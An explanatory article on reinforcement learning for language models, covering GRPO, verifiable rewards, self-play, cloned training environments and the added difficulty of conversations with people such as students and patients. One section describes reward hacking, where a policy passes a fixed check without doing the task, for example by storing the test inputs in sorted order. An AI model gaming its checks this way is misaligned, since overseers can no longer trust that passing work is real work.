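# Transfer of reinforcement learning from verifiable domains to settings involving people

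## The basic ideas of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that highly rated behavior becomes more likely. The method has produced very strong game players, and since late 2024 it has driven much of the progress of language models in mathematics and programming. In those fields a program can score each attempt, and another attempt is easy to run. When the task is to tutor a pupil, calm an angry customer, advise a patient or negotiate a price, success depends on the other person's aims and reactions, and the system cannot return that person to their earlier state and try again. Researchers are still working out how far the method, and the skills it builds, can transfer from checkable tasks to work with people. Most of their vocabulary comes from ordinary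 reinforcement learning.

### The training loop

Training changes a policy, the rule that chooses the next action based on the observations so far. The environment is everything that responds to the policy's actions, including any person it interacts with. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these parts with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the action is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Physics determines how fast the room warms or cools, and the policy can influence this only through the heater.

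At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. In each round, the policy reads the state and chooses an action, the room's temperature changes, and the action earns a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the policy slightly to favor actions that scored well. After many rounds, the thermostat heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm.

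One complete attempt at a task, from start to finish, is a rollout. The rewards along a rollout add up to its return. Chance plays a part in where a rollout starts, in what the policy does and in how the environment responds, so a single return is a poor measure of a policy. The goal of training is therefore to raise the expected return, the average over all the rollouts the policy might produce:

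J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of an immediate one.

Language models learn through a family of procedures called policy gradient methods. For every action in a rollout, these methods compute the small change to the policy's parameters (the numbers inside the model) that would make that action more likely. They then multiply that change by a measure of how good the outcome was, so the action becomes more likely if the measure is positive and less likely if it is negative.

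Some algebra makes this practical. The probability of a whole rollout is the probability of the starting state, times the probability of each action under the policy, times the probability of each response by the environment. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms in that sum depend on the policy's parameters, so the environment's terms drop out of the gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) points out that it is enough to run the policy and observe the rewards. The method doesn't require an equation for the environment, so it can be used even when the environment includes a person.

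Roitman notes that the simplest version of the method needs thousands of samples for stable updates, because each estimate depends on the chance outcomes of individual rollouts and is therefore noisy. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the expected return, from the actual return. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse the action did than usual.

### States and observations

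Most policies, unlike the thermostat, cannot observe everything that matters to their task. This is called partial observability. In this case, the state is the full condition of the environment, and the observation is the part of it that the policy receives.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of WebShop, an online shopping task for language models. The observation is the current web page and the shopping instruction, so the model doesn't see the rest of the shop. The action is a short text command, such as a search or a click on the "buy now" button. The environment then returns the next page, a reward and a signal that shows whether the task is over.

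Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a framework that *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) credits to Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy does not have access to the current state, so it chooses each action based on the history of all observations and actions so far. In practice, a language model can take in only a limited amount of that history, and the reward often arrives only once, at the end of the episode.

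When the environment includes a person, more of the state is hidden. An agent helping a customer observes the customer's messages, but the state also includes what the customer wants, already knows and is willing to put up with. Two customers may open with the same message and need opposite answers, so the best action may be to ask a question.

### Language models as policies

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one of them. The model is therefore already a policy, though there is still a choice about what to count as an action.

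For mathematics problems and single questions, researchers most often treat the whole response as one action. The prompt is the state, and one prompt with one answer makes up the entire rollout. Lambert stresses how far this departs from classical reinforcement learning, since the answer has no influence on the next prompt, which comes from a dataset. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the arrangement as a decision problem with a single step and contrasts it with "agentic" training, in which a model takes many steps under partial observability and each action changes what comes next.

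Conversation is a many-step problem. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which presents a framework for training language-model agents, defines one action as the entire sequence of tokens from a single call to the model. By this definition, each turn by the assistant (the language model being trained to interact with a person) is one action, and the person's reply is the next observation. A tutoring session with twenty assistant turns is a rollout of twenty actions. If the only reward is a test score at the end, the score alone does not show which of those turns contributed to it.

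Some algorithms treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, and estimate a separate advantage for each token. But when the reward is given for the whole response, there is little reason to value early tokens differently from late ones, and Lambert reports that practitioners almost always set γ to 1, which turns discounting off. He thinks discounting may matter again as models take real sequences of steps with different consequences.

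### Imitation and trial

Language models do most of their learning by imitation. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next token in large amounts of text. In instruction fine-tuning, they do the same with example conversations, so that they answer a question instead of continuing it with more questions. In both stages, the training signal applies to each token and makes the model more likely to reproduce text that somebody has already written.

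In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs. It writes a full answer and receives a single score for it, and the update makes similar answers more or less likely depending on that score. Lambert notes that the model learns which of several responses is better without anyone supplying the ideal one, and that it also learns what to avoid, because training makes bad answers less likely.

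Roitman argues that a model that generates new text and receives rewards can find strategies that no demonstrator wrote down, whereas a model that imitates "can never exceed the quality of its training data". The claim about imitation is too strong, because a model that has absorbed the work of many people may well outperform most of them on a given task. But demonstrations limit imitation in a way that they do not limit learning by trial, and the limit matters most where good demonstrations are scarce.

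Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the policy at least occasionally produces. A model that never produces a correct proof, for example, never gets rewarded for one. So developers normally begin by training the model to imitate examples, and turn to reinforcement learning once it succeeds some of the time.

### Comparing attempts within a group

Turning a reward into an advantage requires a baseline. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets this baseline from a second neural network that learns to predict returns. This network is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses less of both and has since become a standard choice for training models to reason.

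GRPO lets the policy attempt the same prompt several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. For attempt i in a group,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the attempt receives the same advantage Aᵢ, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour along with the rest. Over many attempts this effect tends to cancel out, provided that detours are no more common in successes than in failures.

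Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, the group size used in the experiments in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Two attempts reach the right answer and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the six others less likely. The advantages sum to zero, so the policy learns from the differences in reward within the group.

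The same arithmetic for other outcomes shows how the size of the push depends on the success rate:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
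| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both get a strong push. Lambert describes a proposal by Liu and colleagues (2025) to drop the division by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all attempts have the same outcome. He notes that dropping it weakens the signal from hard problems where only one or two attempts succeed, and those may be the problems most worth learning from.

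The top and bottom rows matter most in practice. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so software adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The group then provides no training signal, even though the computer has done the work of eight attempts. One refinement of GRPO, which Lambert also describes, removes such groups from the training batch.

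A larger group of attempts helps with hard problems. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred tries, eight attempts will all fail about 92 percent of the time. With 64 attempts, the number *DeepSeekMath* used for each question, that happens about 53 percent of the time. This requires a replayable task, meaning one that can be reset to the same start and attempted many times in parallel. A written prompt is replayable, but a conversation with a particular customer is not.

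### Two sources of reward

GRPO can use any numerical score for an attempt, whatever its source. *DeepSeekMath* itself used scores from a trained model. Most rewards used to train language models come from two sources.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a new response. The policy then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from its starting model. OpenAI used RLHF to train the first version of ChatGPT. The method suits qualities such as clarity or tact, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

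Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed check, such as comparing an attempt with the known answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on a piece of code. The reward is typically 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, introduced the name, but the idea of rewarding correct outcomes is much older.

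### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy if the current version of the policy produced them, and off-policy if they come from anything else, such as an earlier version, another model or a person. The policy gradient calculation assumes on-policy data because it averages over the rollouts that the current policy would produce. Each update changes the policy slightly, so rollouts from before the update are, strictly speaking, off-policy.

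Roitman estimates that generating fresh responses takes up about 60 percent of the computation in this kind of training, so developers make several updates from each batch. In one of their settings, Huang and colleagues generated a batch of attempts, split it into eight parts and updated the policy once on each. By the last part, the policy had been updated seven times since it generated the attempts. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. PPO and GRPO also clip this ratio, commonly to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once an update has moved a token's ratio past that range in the favored direction, the token stops contributing to further updates on that batch.

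Such corrections work while the old and new policies are close. They become unreliable when the policies differ a great deal, because a few rollouts with very large ratios then outweigh the rest. The problem is hardest in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recorded interactions and collects no new ones. Offline learning is attractive for work with people because call centers and clinics already have records, and learning from them doesn't expose new customers or patients to a half-trained system. But a transcript contains only the patient's answer to the question the doctor actually asked, so it doesn't show how the patient would have answered a different question from the policy.

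## Why reinforcement learning works in games, mathematics and code

In Go, a program can set up the same position any number of times, try a different move each time, and use the rules to determine what follows and who wins. Mathematics and programming problems are nearly as easy to repeat and score. A program can't do this with a medical transcript, which records only what happened once.

### Games

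AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, started with random moves and learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it trained. For each move, the program used its neural network to explore 1,600 simulated lines of play, and this search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. The program played both sides to the end of the game, and the winner under the rules of Go received +1 and the loser −1. Training then adjusted the network to predict the winner from each position and to favor the moves that the search had ranked highly, which made the next round of search stronger.

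AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The team also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human moves. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program could beat it within 24 hours of training.

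Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a more general version of the procedure, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They trained a separate network for each game and matched it against a leading program:

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
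| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60–0–40 |

The chess figure works out at roughly 1,360 games per second, which took 5,000 of Google's specialized chips.

AlphaZero used the rules to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to recognize the end of a game and to score it. The same small body of code therefore simulated and scored games exactly. Because the simulator could start from any position, the search supplied a training target for every move, so the network learned from much more than the final result. Self-play also provided an opponent that matched its own strength at every stage. This is an advantage in games with a winner and a loser, but in cooperative games, a policy trained only by playing with itself often plays badly with people.

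### Mathematics and programming problems

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much simple answer checks could improve a language model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, and skipped instruction fine-tuning. They trained it with GRPO on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, using fixed checks to score the answers. In mathematics, the model had to give its answer in a set format, such as inside a box. It also earned a reward for placing its reasoning between the required tags, but the reasoning itself was not scored.

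Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. A single attempt could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students. Its answers grew much longer during training. The model also checked its steps more often and tried more alternative approaches, although neither behavior earned a reward of its own.

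The starting model mattered because it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Guo and colleagues think this ability came from the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining data. If a model solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time, about 93 percent of its groups of 16 attempts will include at least one success. AlphaZero, by contrast, could start from random play because every decisive game has a winner.

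DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single argument, and its performance on writing and open-ended questions was limited. DeepSeek added rounds of training, including some with example conversations and learned rewards, before releasing the finished model, DeepSeek-R1. Even that model improved little over its predecessor on software engineering, because evaluating a change to a large program took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

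Developers have since taken the approach much further. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI says the model came from advances in pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so the score reflects more than reinforcement learning.

### The conditions for easy training

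In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. Filling in a Sudoku takes many tries, but anyone can check a finished grid. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some proposals are much harder to check than to make, such as a new diet, which can be described in a sentence but takes years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. Checking answers to a mathematics problem takes little effort once somebody has written an answer key, and so does checking a program once somebody has written a good set of test cases.

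Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. By verifiable he means that the task has five properties:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Fast to verify:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scalable to verify:** many checks can run at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
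- **Continuous reward:** it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

A competition problem with an answer key has all of these properties except continuous reward, since an answer is either right or wrong. Software engineering tasks in DeepSeek's project took too long to evaluate.

Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check. AI's success on them is consistent with the law but tests it only weakly, because it doesn't show how well AI would have learned the tasks that were left out.

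Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a shorter list in November 2025. He wrote that an environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Nearly all of Wei's properties concern scoring, while Karpathy's list also covers how easily the system can make each attempt.

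Wei treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. This is right for a mathematics problem, because an attempt is only text and leaves the problem unchanged, but not when an attempt changes something outside the model. For example, a shop can instantly confirm that an order went through, but the order has used up stock and money.

### Why training needs so many attempts

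A pass-or-fail reward carries very little information. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail result gives at most one bit of information on average, however long the attempt was. If the probability of success is p, the average is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.1 and about 0.08 when p is 0.01.

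In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, where a model learns from every token. Early in pretraining, a model can learn at most around 16 bits from each token, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Later the model can guess much of what comes next, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain to be learned. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens that ends in a pass or a fail provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. An attempt at a long computer task may take a million tokens, which lowers the figure further. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computing.

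According to DeepSeek's figures, training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 5.3 million attempts. These carried at most 5.3 million bits of information about which answers were correct, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. The base model's pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, or more than 5 terabytes at 3 bits per token. Yet the reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score by 62 points. Training needs millions of attempts because each one provides so little information, but the number of bits is a poor guide to how much the training achieves.

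Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a reward that gives partial credit could carry more information. He also notes that knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, while much of the text in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is of little use. He guesses that reinforcement learning builds great depth in the areas it trains and little breadth beyond them, though experiments are needed to determine how far skills spread.

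The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel had made a similar argument about how little information reinforcement learning provides, but in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) he sees a possible benefit. An update based on so little information changes the model only as much as success requires, which helps the model keep what it already knows. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that reinforcement learning teaches too little, but it doesn't reduce the resources needed for the attempts, which are the subject of Patel's main argument.

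### Replayability and computer use

In a June 2026 essay, Patel asks why AI had made slower progress in computer use than in programming. Computer use means operating ordinary software as a person would, with a screen, mouse and keyboard. Success is usually easy to check, for example by whether an item was ordered. But Patel argues that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many attempts can run in parallel against a replayable simulator that always responds in the same way. A developer can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout. Since models need so many attempts to learn, Patel expects them to struggle wherever developers can't build a replayable target.

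He acknowledges that the slow progress could have other explanations. Models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so slow progress alone can't prove his point. A better test is to make the software replayable and see whether training then works, which several groups did in 2026.

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), Chae, Park and Ritter gave a coding agent screenshots of 149 real websites and had it rebuild each one as a working copy with its own database and reset script. A copy took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. The work dates from March 2026, so when Patel said three months later that cloning was too laborious to scale, his remark was already becoming outdated. The researchers had two small models attempt tasks on 97 of the copies and trained them to imitate their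 own successful attempts. On a test with websites left out of training, one model's success rate rose from 7.9 to 13.9 percent, and the other's rose by 9.1 percentage points.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, worked on a larger scale. Their coding agents built 94 imitation web applications, to which they added 16 desktop programs. A training program can load any starting state into one of the web applications, such as a full inbox or an empty one, and hundreds of attempts can run side by side without affecting each other. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model with a relative of GRPO:

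| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before → after | WebArena, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Larger | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

OSWorld-Verified measures how well a model uses desktop software, and WebArena uses websites that were not among the 94. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model was trained to imitate another model's successes and scored about 53 percent on OSWorld-Verified, so its later gain came from trial and error. Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once, so the two-point gain on WebArena could be due to chance.

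*CUA-Universe* (Yanfeng Wang, 2026) describes a pipeline that turned 16 real applications into reproducible virtual machines. A fairly small model trained on the resulting data gained 16.8 points on OSWorld. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, found that training in synthetic environments improved results on web, command-line and screen-based tests outside the training set.

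This is good evidence that practice on replayable copies helps, but weaker evidence that replayability was what had been missing, because the copies came with thousands of new tasks and automatic checks for them.

Models have improved quickly at computer use. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent in August 2026. Longer tasks remain harder. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that, according to Epoch AI, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. At the benchmark's release in June 2026, the best model completed 20.6 percent of them in full, as *OSWorld2.0* (2026) reports. The company Steel's leaderboard now lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7 percent, but Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. GPT-6 Astra's widely quoted 72.6 percent is a partial score, the average share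 of each task's checkpoints that it passed.

Patel's complaint is therefore out of date for short tasks but still partly valid for long ones. These scores don't distinguish the effect of cloned software from that of larger models or better visual data. The leading developers seem to want more realistic practice material. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* announced a partnership with a maker of contract software to create training tasks based on the kind of work the company's customers do.

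### How a policy can cheat a fixed check

A fixed check tests only what its author thought to include. If a test suite runs a sorting program on ten lists, a program that stores those ten lists in sorted order will pass even if it can't sort any others. Raising the score without doing the task it is meant to measure is called reward hacking. Training makes it more likely, because over millions of attempts the policy may find a shortcut, which the reward then reinforces.

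Guo and colleagues chose fixed checks for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit learned reward models during long training runs. Fixed checks are harder to exploit, but somebody still has to write them well. Wang and colleagues found that if one coding agent prepares both a task's finished state and the check for it, the check tends to retrace how the agent built that state instead of testing whether the task was done. They therefore split the work between two agents and hid the first agent's code from the second. Their checks still look only at the final state, so an agent that wrecks a document and then recreates it gets the same score as one that makes a clean edit.

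Chae and colleagues asked four graduate students to examine 30 of their automatically generated tasks. The students judged the check to be correct in 76 percent of cases. Most errors arose because resetting a website's database filled it with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the page and the reward was wrong.

### When the simulator is only a stand-in

A chess simulator follows the same rules as a real game, so a policy that wins in training also wins in real games. Most other uses of reinforcement learning need a simulator that stands in for a real system. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) distinguishes two uses for such simulators. A "digital twin" is a near-exact replica in which developers train the policy they then deploy in the real system. A "vibe simulator" is much cruder. Developers use it to test whether their method of collecting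 data, training and evaluating works at all, then discard the policy and train a new one on data from the real system.

Jiang, who researches reinforcement learning, noticed that he and a collaborator meant different things by "simulator" when he suggested building one for a wireless network. The collaborator had a digital twin in mind and objected that modeling how the radio waves reflect would be a huge project in itself. Jiang only wanted something easy to build that he could use for debugging.

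The distinction also applies to an old dispute about resets. The Go-Explore algorithm solved the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge by repeatedly returning to points it had already reached, which some researchers called cheating. Jiang argues that such resets are legitimate if the eventual application has an accurate simulator, but not if the algorithm is supposed to learn in a real system, where earlier states cannot be restored.

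Developers build the cloned websites as digital twins, so that agents trained on them will work on real sites, but the copies aren't exact. Wang and colleagues' applications leave out logins, network delays, limits on how often a user may send requests, and rare server failures. Developers can at least find such omissions by comparing the copy with the original, and add what is missing. Jiang is more doubtful about accurate simulators for tasks that depend on human psychology or biology, although he mentions language models that imitate users as worth trying.

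## What changes when a person is part of the task

Suppose a language model is tutoring a student who has added the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately and written that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The tutor could explain common denominators, ask how the student got the answer, or point out that 2/5 is less than 1/2. With a Go position or a programming problem, a developer could try every option many times and reinforce whatever worked. None of the conditions that make this possible fully holds with the student.

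### The person as the transition function

The transition function is the rule that determines what happens next, given the current state and the action. In chess it is the rules of the game, and for the thermostat it is the physics of the room. In a conversation it is the other person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes people as highly random transition functions who rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

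The tutor's reply therefore affects what it must respond to next. If it explains common denominators, the student may copy the method without understanding it. If it points out that 2/5 is less than 1/2, this student may see the mistake, while another who made the same one may not know which fraction is larger. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained language models can predict the next state about 99 percent of the time in some structured text worlds, but a student's next message rarely has a single correct prediction.

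GRPO needs to compare several attempts from the same starting point, but a student can't return to that point after hearing the tutor's first explanation. A developer could recruit several students who made the same mistake, but the results would then reflect differences between the students as well as the quality of the replies. If one student was about to spot the error anyway, training would reinforce whatever the tutor wrote. Assigning replies to students at random would average out these differences, but only over many students.

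### Hidden and changing goals

When a student asks for help with 1/2 + 1/3, the sum has one correct answer, but a good reply also depends on what the student wants, which might be to finish the homework before dinner or to be ready for a test. In the training setup of Suh and colleagues, the language models that score a conversation receive a summary of the user's goal. The assistant sees only the conversation, so to score well it has to work out the goal from what the user writes.

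People don't always reveal what they know or whether they are following. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, note that many patients deliberately withhold information a doctor needs, and that others remember it only when asked in the right way. In education, *Development of a self-report instrument for measuring in-class student engagement* identifies pretending to engage as a significant problem that teachers have overlooked. A student who writes "ok, I get it" could understand, be bored or want to stop.

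A person's goal can also form during the conversation. Lin and Tomlin give the example of someone buying a first espresso machine, who starts with a vague wish for a good one. After seeing real options, the buyer imagines scrubbing the machine every week and has to decide how much more to pay for one that is easier to clean. Similarly, the student may at first want only the answer and then become curious about why the method failed.

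*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) represents a user's goal as a task plus a set of details, only some of which the user has mentioned. The user can reveal a detail, revise one or switch to another task. For example, a student working with a tutor might add that the teacher wants the working shown, correct a plus sign in the problem to a minus, or move on to multiplying fractions. After a revision or a switch, some of what the tutor has learned from the conversation is out of date.

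### Requests spread over several turns

Models have trouble even with a fixed goal when the user reveals it gradually. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in May 2025), using six kinds of task that already had automatic scoring. They took 90 to 120 instructions of each kind and split each one into pieces. In one mathematics problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150 percent. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit Josh made, then gives the price, the repair cost and the rise in value in separate messages.

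The models received each request in three forms: the original in one message, all the pieces as a list in one message, and one piece per turn. In the last form, GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose the piece that best fitted the assistant's latest reply. The list served as a control, to check whether the rewording alone did any damage. The team tested 15 models, with ten runs for each instruction in each form. GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models, scored as follows out of 100:

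| Task | Original request | List of pieces | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Document summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, performance fell by an average of 39 percent when the models received the pieces one at a time. When they received the pieces together in a list, they kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

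The models' performance fell mostly because they became less consistent. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Scores on the good runs fell only 16 percent, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to answer before they had all the facts, guess the missing details, and then build on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the earlier pieces of the instruction in every message helped but didn't restore the original performance.

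This is an easy test of dealing with people. The simulated user cooperates, never changes its goal and has stated everything necessary by the end. The scoring also credits the best answer in the conversation, so a model gets several chances. Laban and colleagues therefore expect larger losses with real users. They concede that revealing one small fact per message is unnatural, but the two models they checked were already much less reliable when the request was split into only two parts. Training on complete, single-message problems may cause the losses, but the experiment doesn't establish this because the researchers compared finished models and didn't vary how they were trained.

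Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33 percent, though some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks (The Decoder, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, February 2026). In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues reran the comparison on five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and the much older GPT-4o lost 0.193. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete requests but not the smallest loss. These losses aren't directly comparable with Laban's because Li, Li and colleagues scored only the final answer.

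Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the failures. They replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, 51 percent of failures became successes and 15 percent of successes became failures. Some of these changes come from generating the answer a second time. In a smaller experiment that controlled for this, removing the earlier replies still helped. On programming tasks, however, removing them lowered performance, probably because the earlier drafts contained useful work.

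The same weakness appears in question answering. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) split up questions that require several facts and found a 17 percent relative loss across ten models working from memory. The loss was 11.7 percent when the models could look up documents using everything the user had written so far.

Tack and colleagues went further and let the simulated user's goal change, with two reveals, two revisions and two switches per conversation. They ended every conversation on the original problem so that the original answer key still applied. GPT-5.5's score fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent on school mathematics and from 86 to 80 percent on software engineering. On the mathematics problems, revealing details gradually lowered its score by only 3 points, while switching tasks lowered it by 11.5. On a web research test, gradual revealing did the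 most harm, lowering its score from 65 to 46 percent. Newer models thus cope well with piecemeal requests on easy problems, but less well when the problem is hard or the goal changes.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, and the scores of every other model tested also fell. The follow-ups may simply be harder questions, though.

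### Outcomes that come late

All of these tests have an answer to check at the end of the conversation. For the student, the outcome that matters is being able to add fractions without help, perhaps a month later. By then a teacher may have covered the topic again, or a friend may have explained it better. If the student passes a test at that point, it's hard to tell how much the tutor helped.

A developer could reward something quicker to measure, such as whether the student feels the session helped, but that reward could favor a less effective teaching style. Many studies have found active learning effective, yet *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 77 percent of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 percent in classes with a lot of it. A developer can't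 apply a standard correction, because the bias isn't the same for everyone. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they had learned more from the active sessions.

Performance during practice can also be a misleading measure of learning. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* describes a field experiment in high school mathematics in which students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4-based tutor did better while practicing with it but worse afterward without it. A version designed to make students do the thinking largely avoided this harm. If the reward had been the number of practice problems solved, training would have pushed the tutor toward giving away answers.

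### Changing students and harmful mistakes

The rules of Go stay the same throughout training, but tutoring is meant to change what a student knows, so a reply that worked on Monday may be useless on Friday. Students as a group change too. Those who are used to getting quick answers from chatbots may have less patience for a tutor that replies with questions, so data from a few years ago may no longer represent the students a new tutor will teach.

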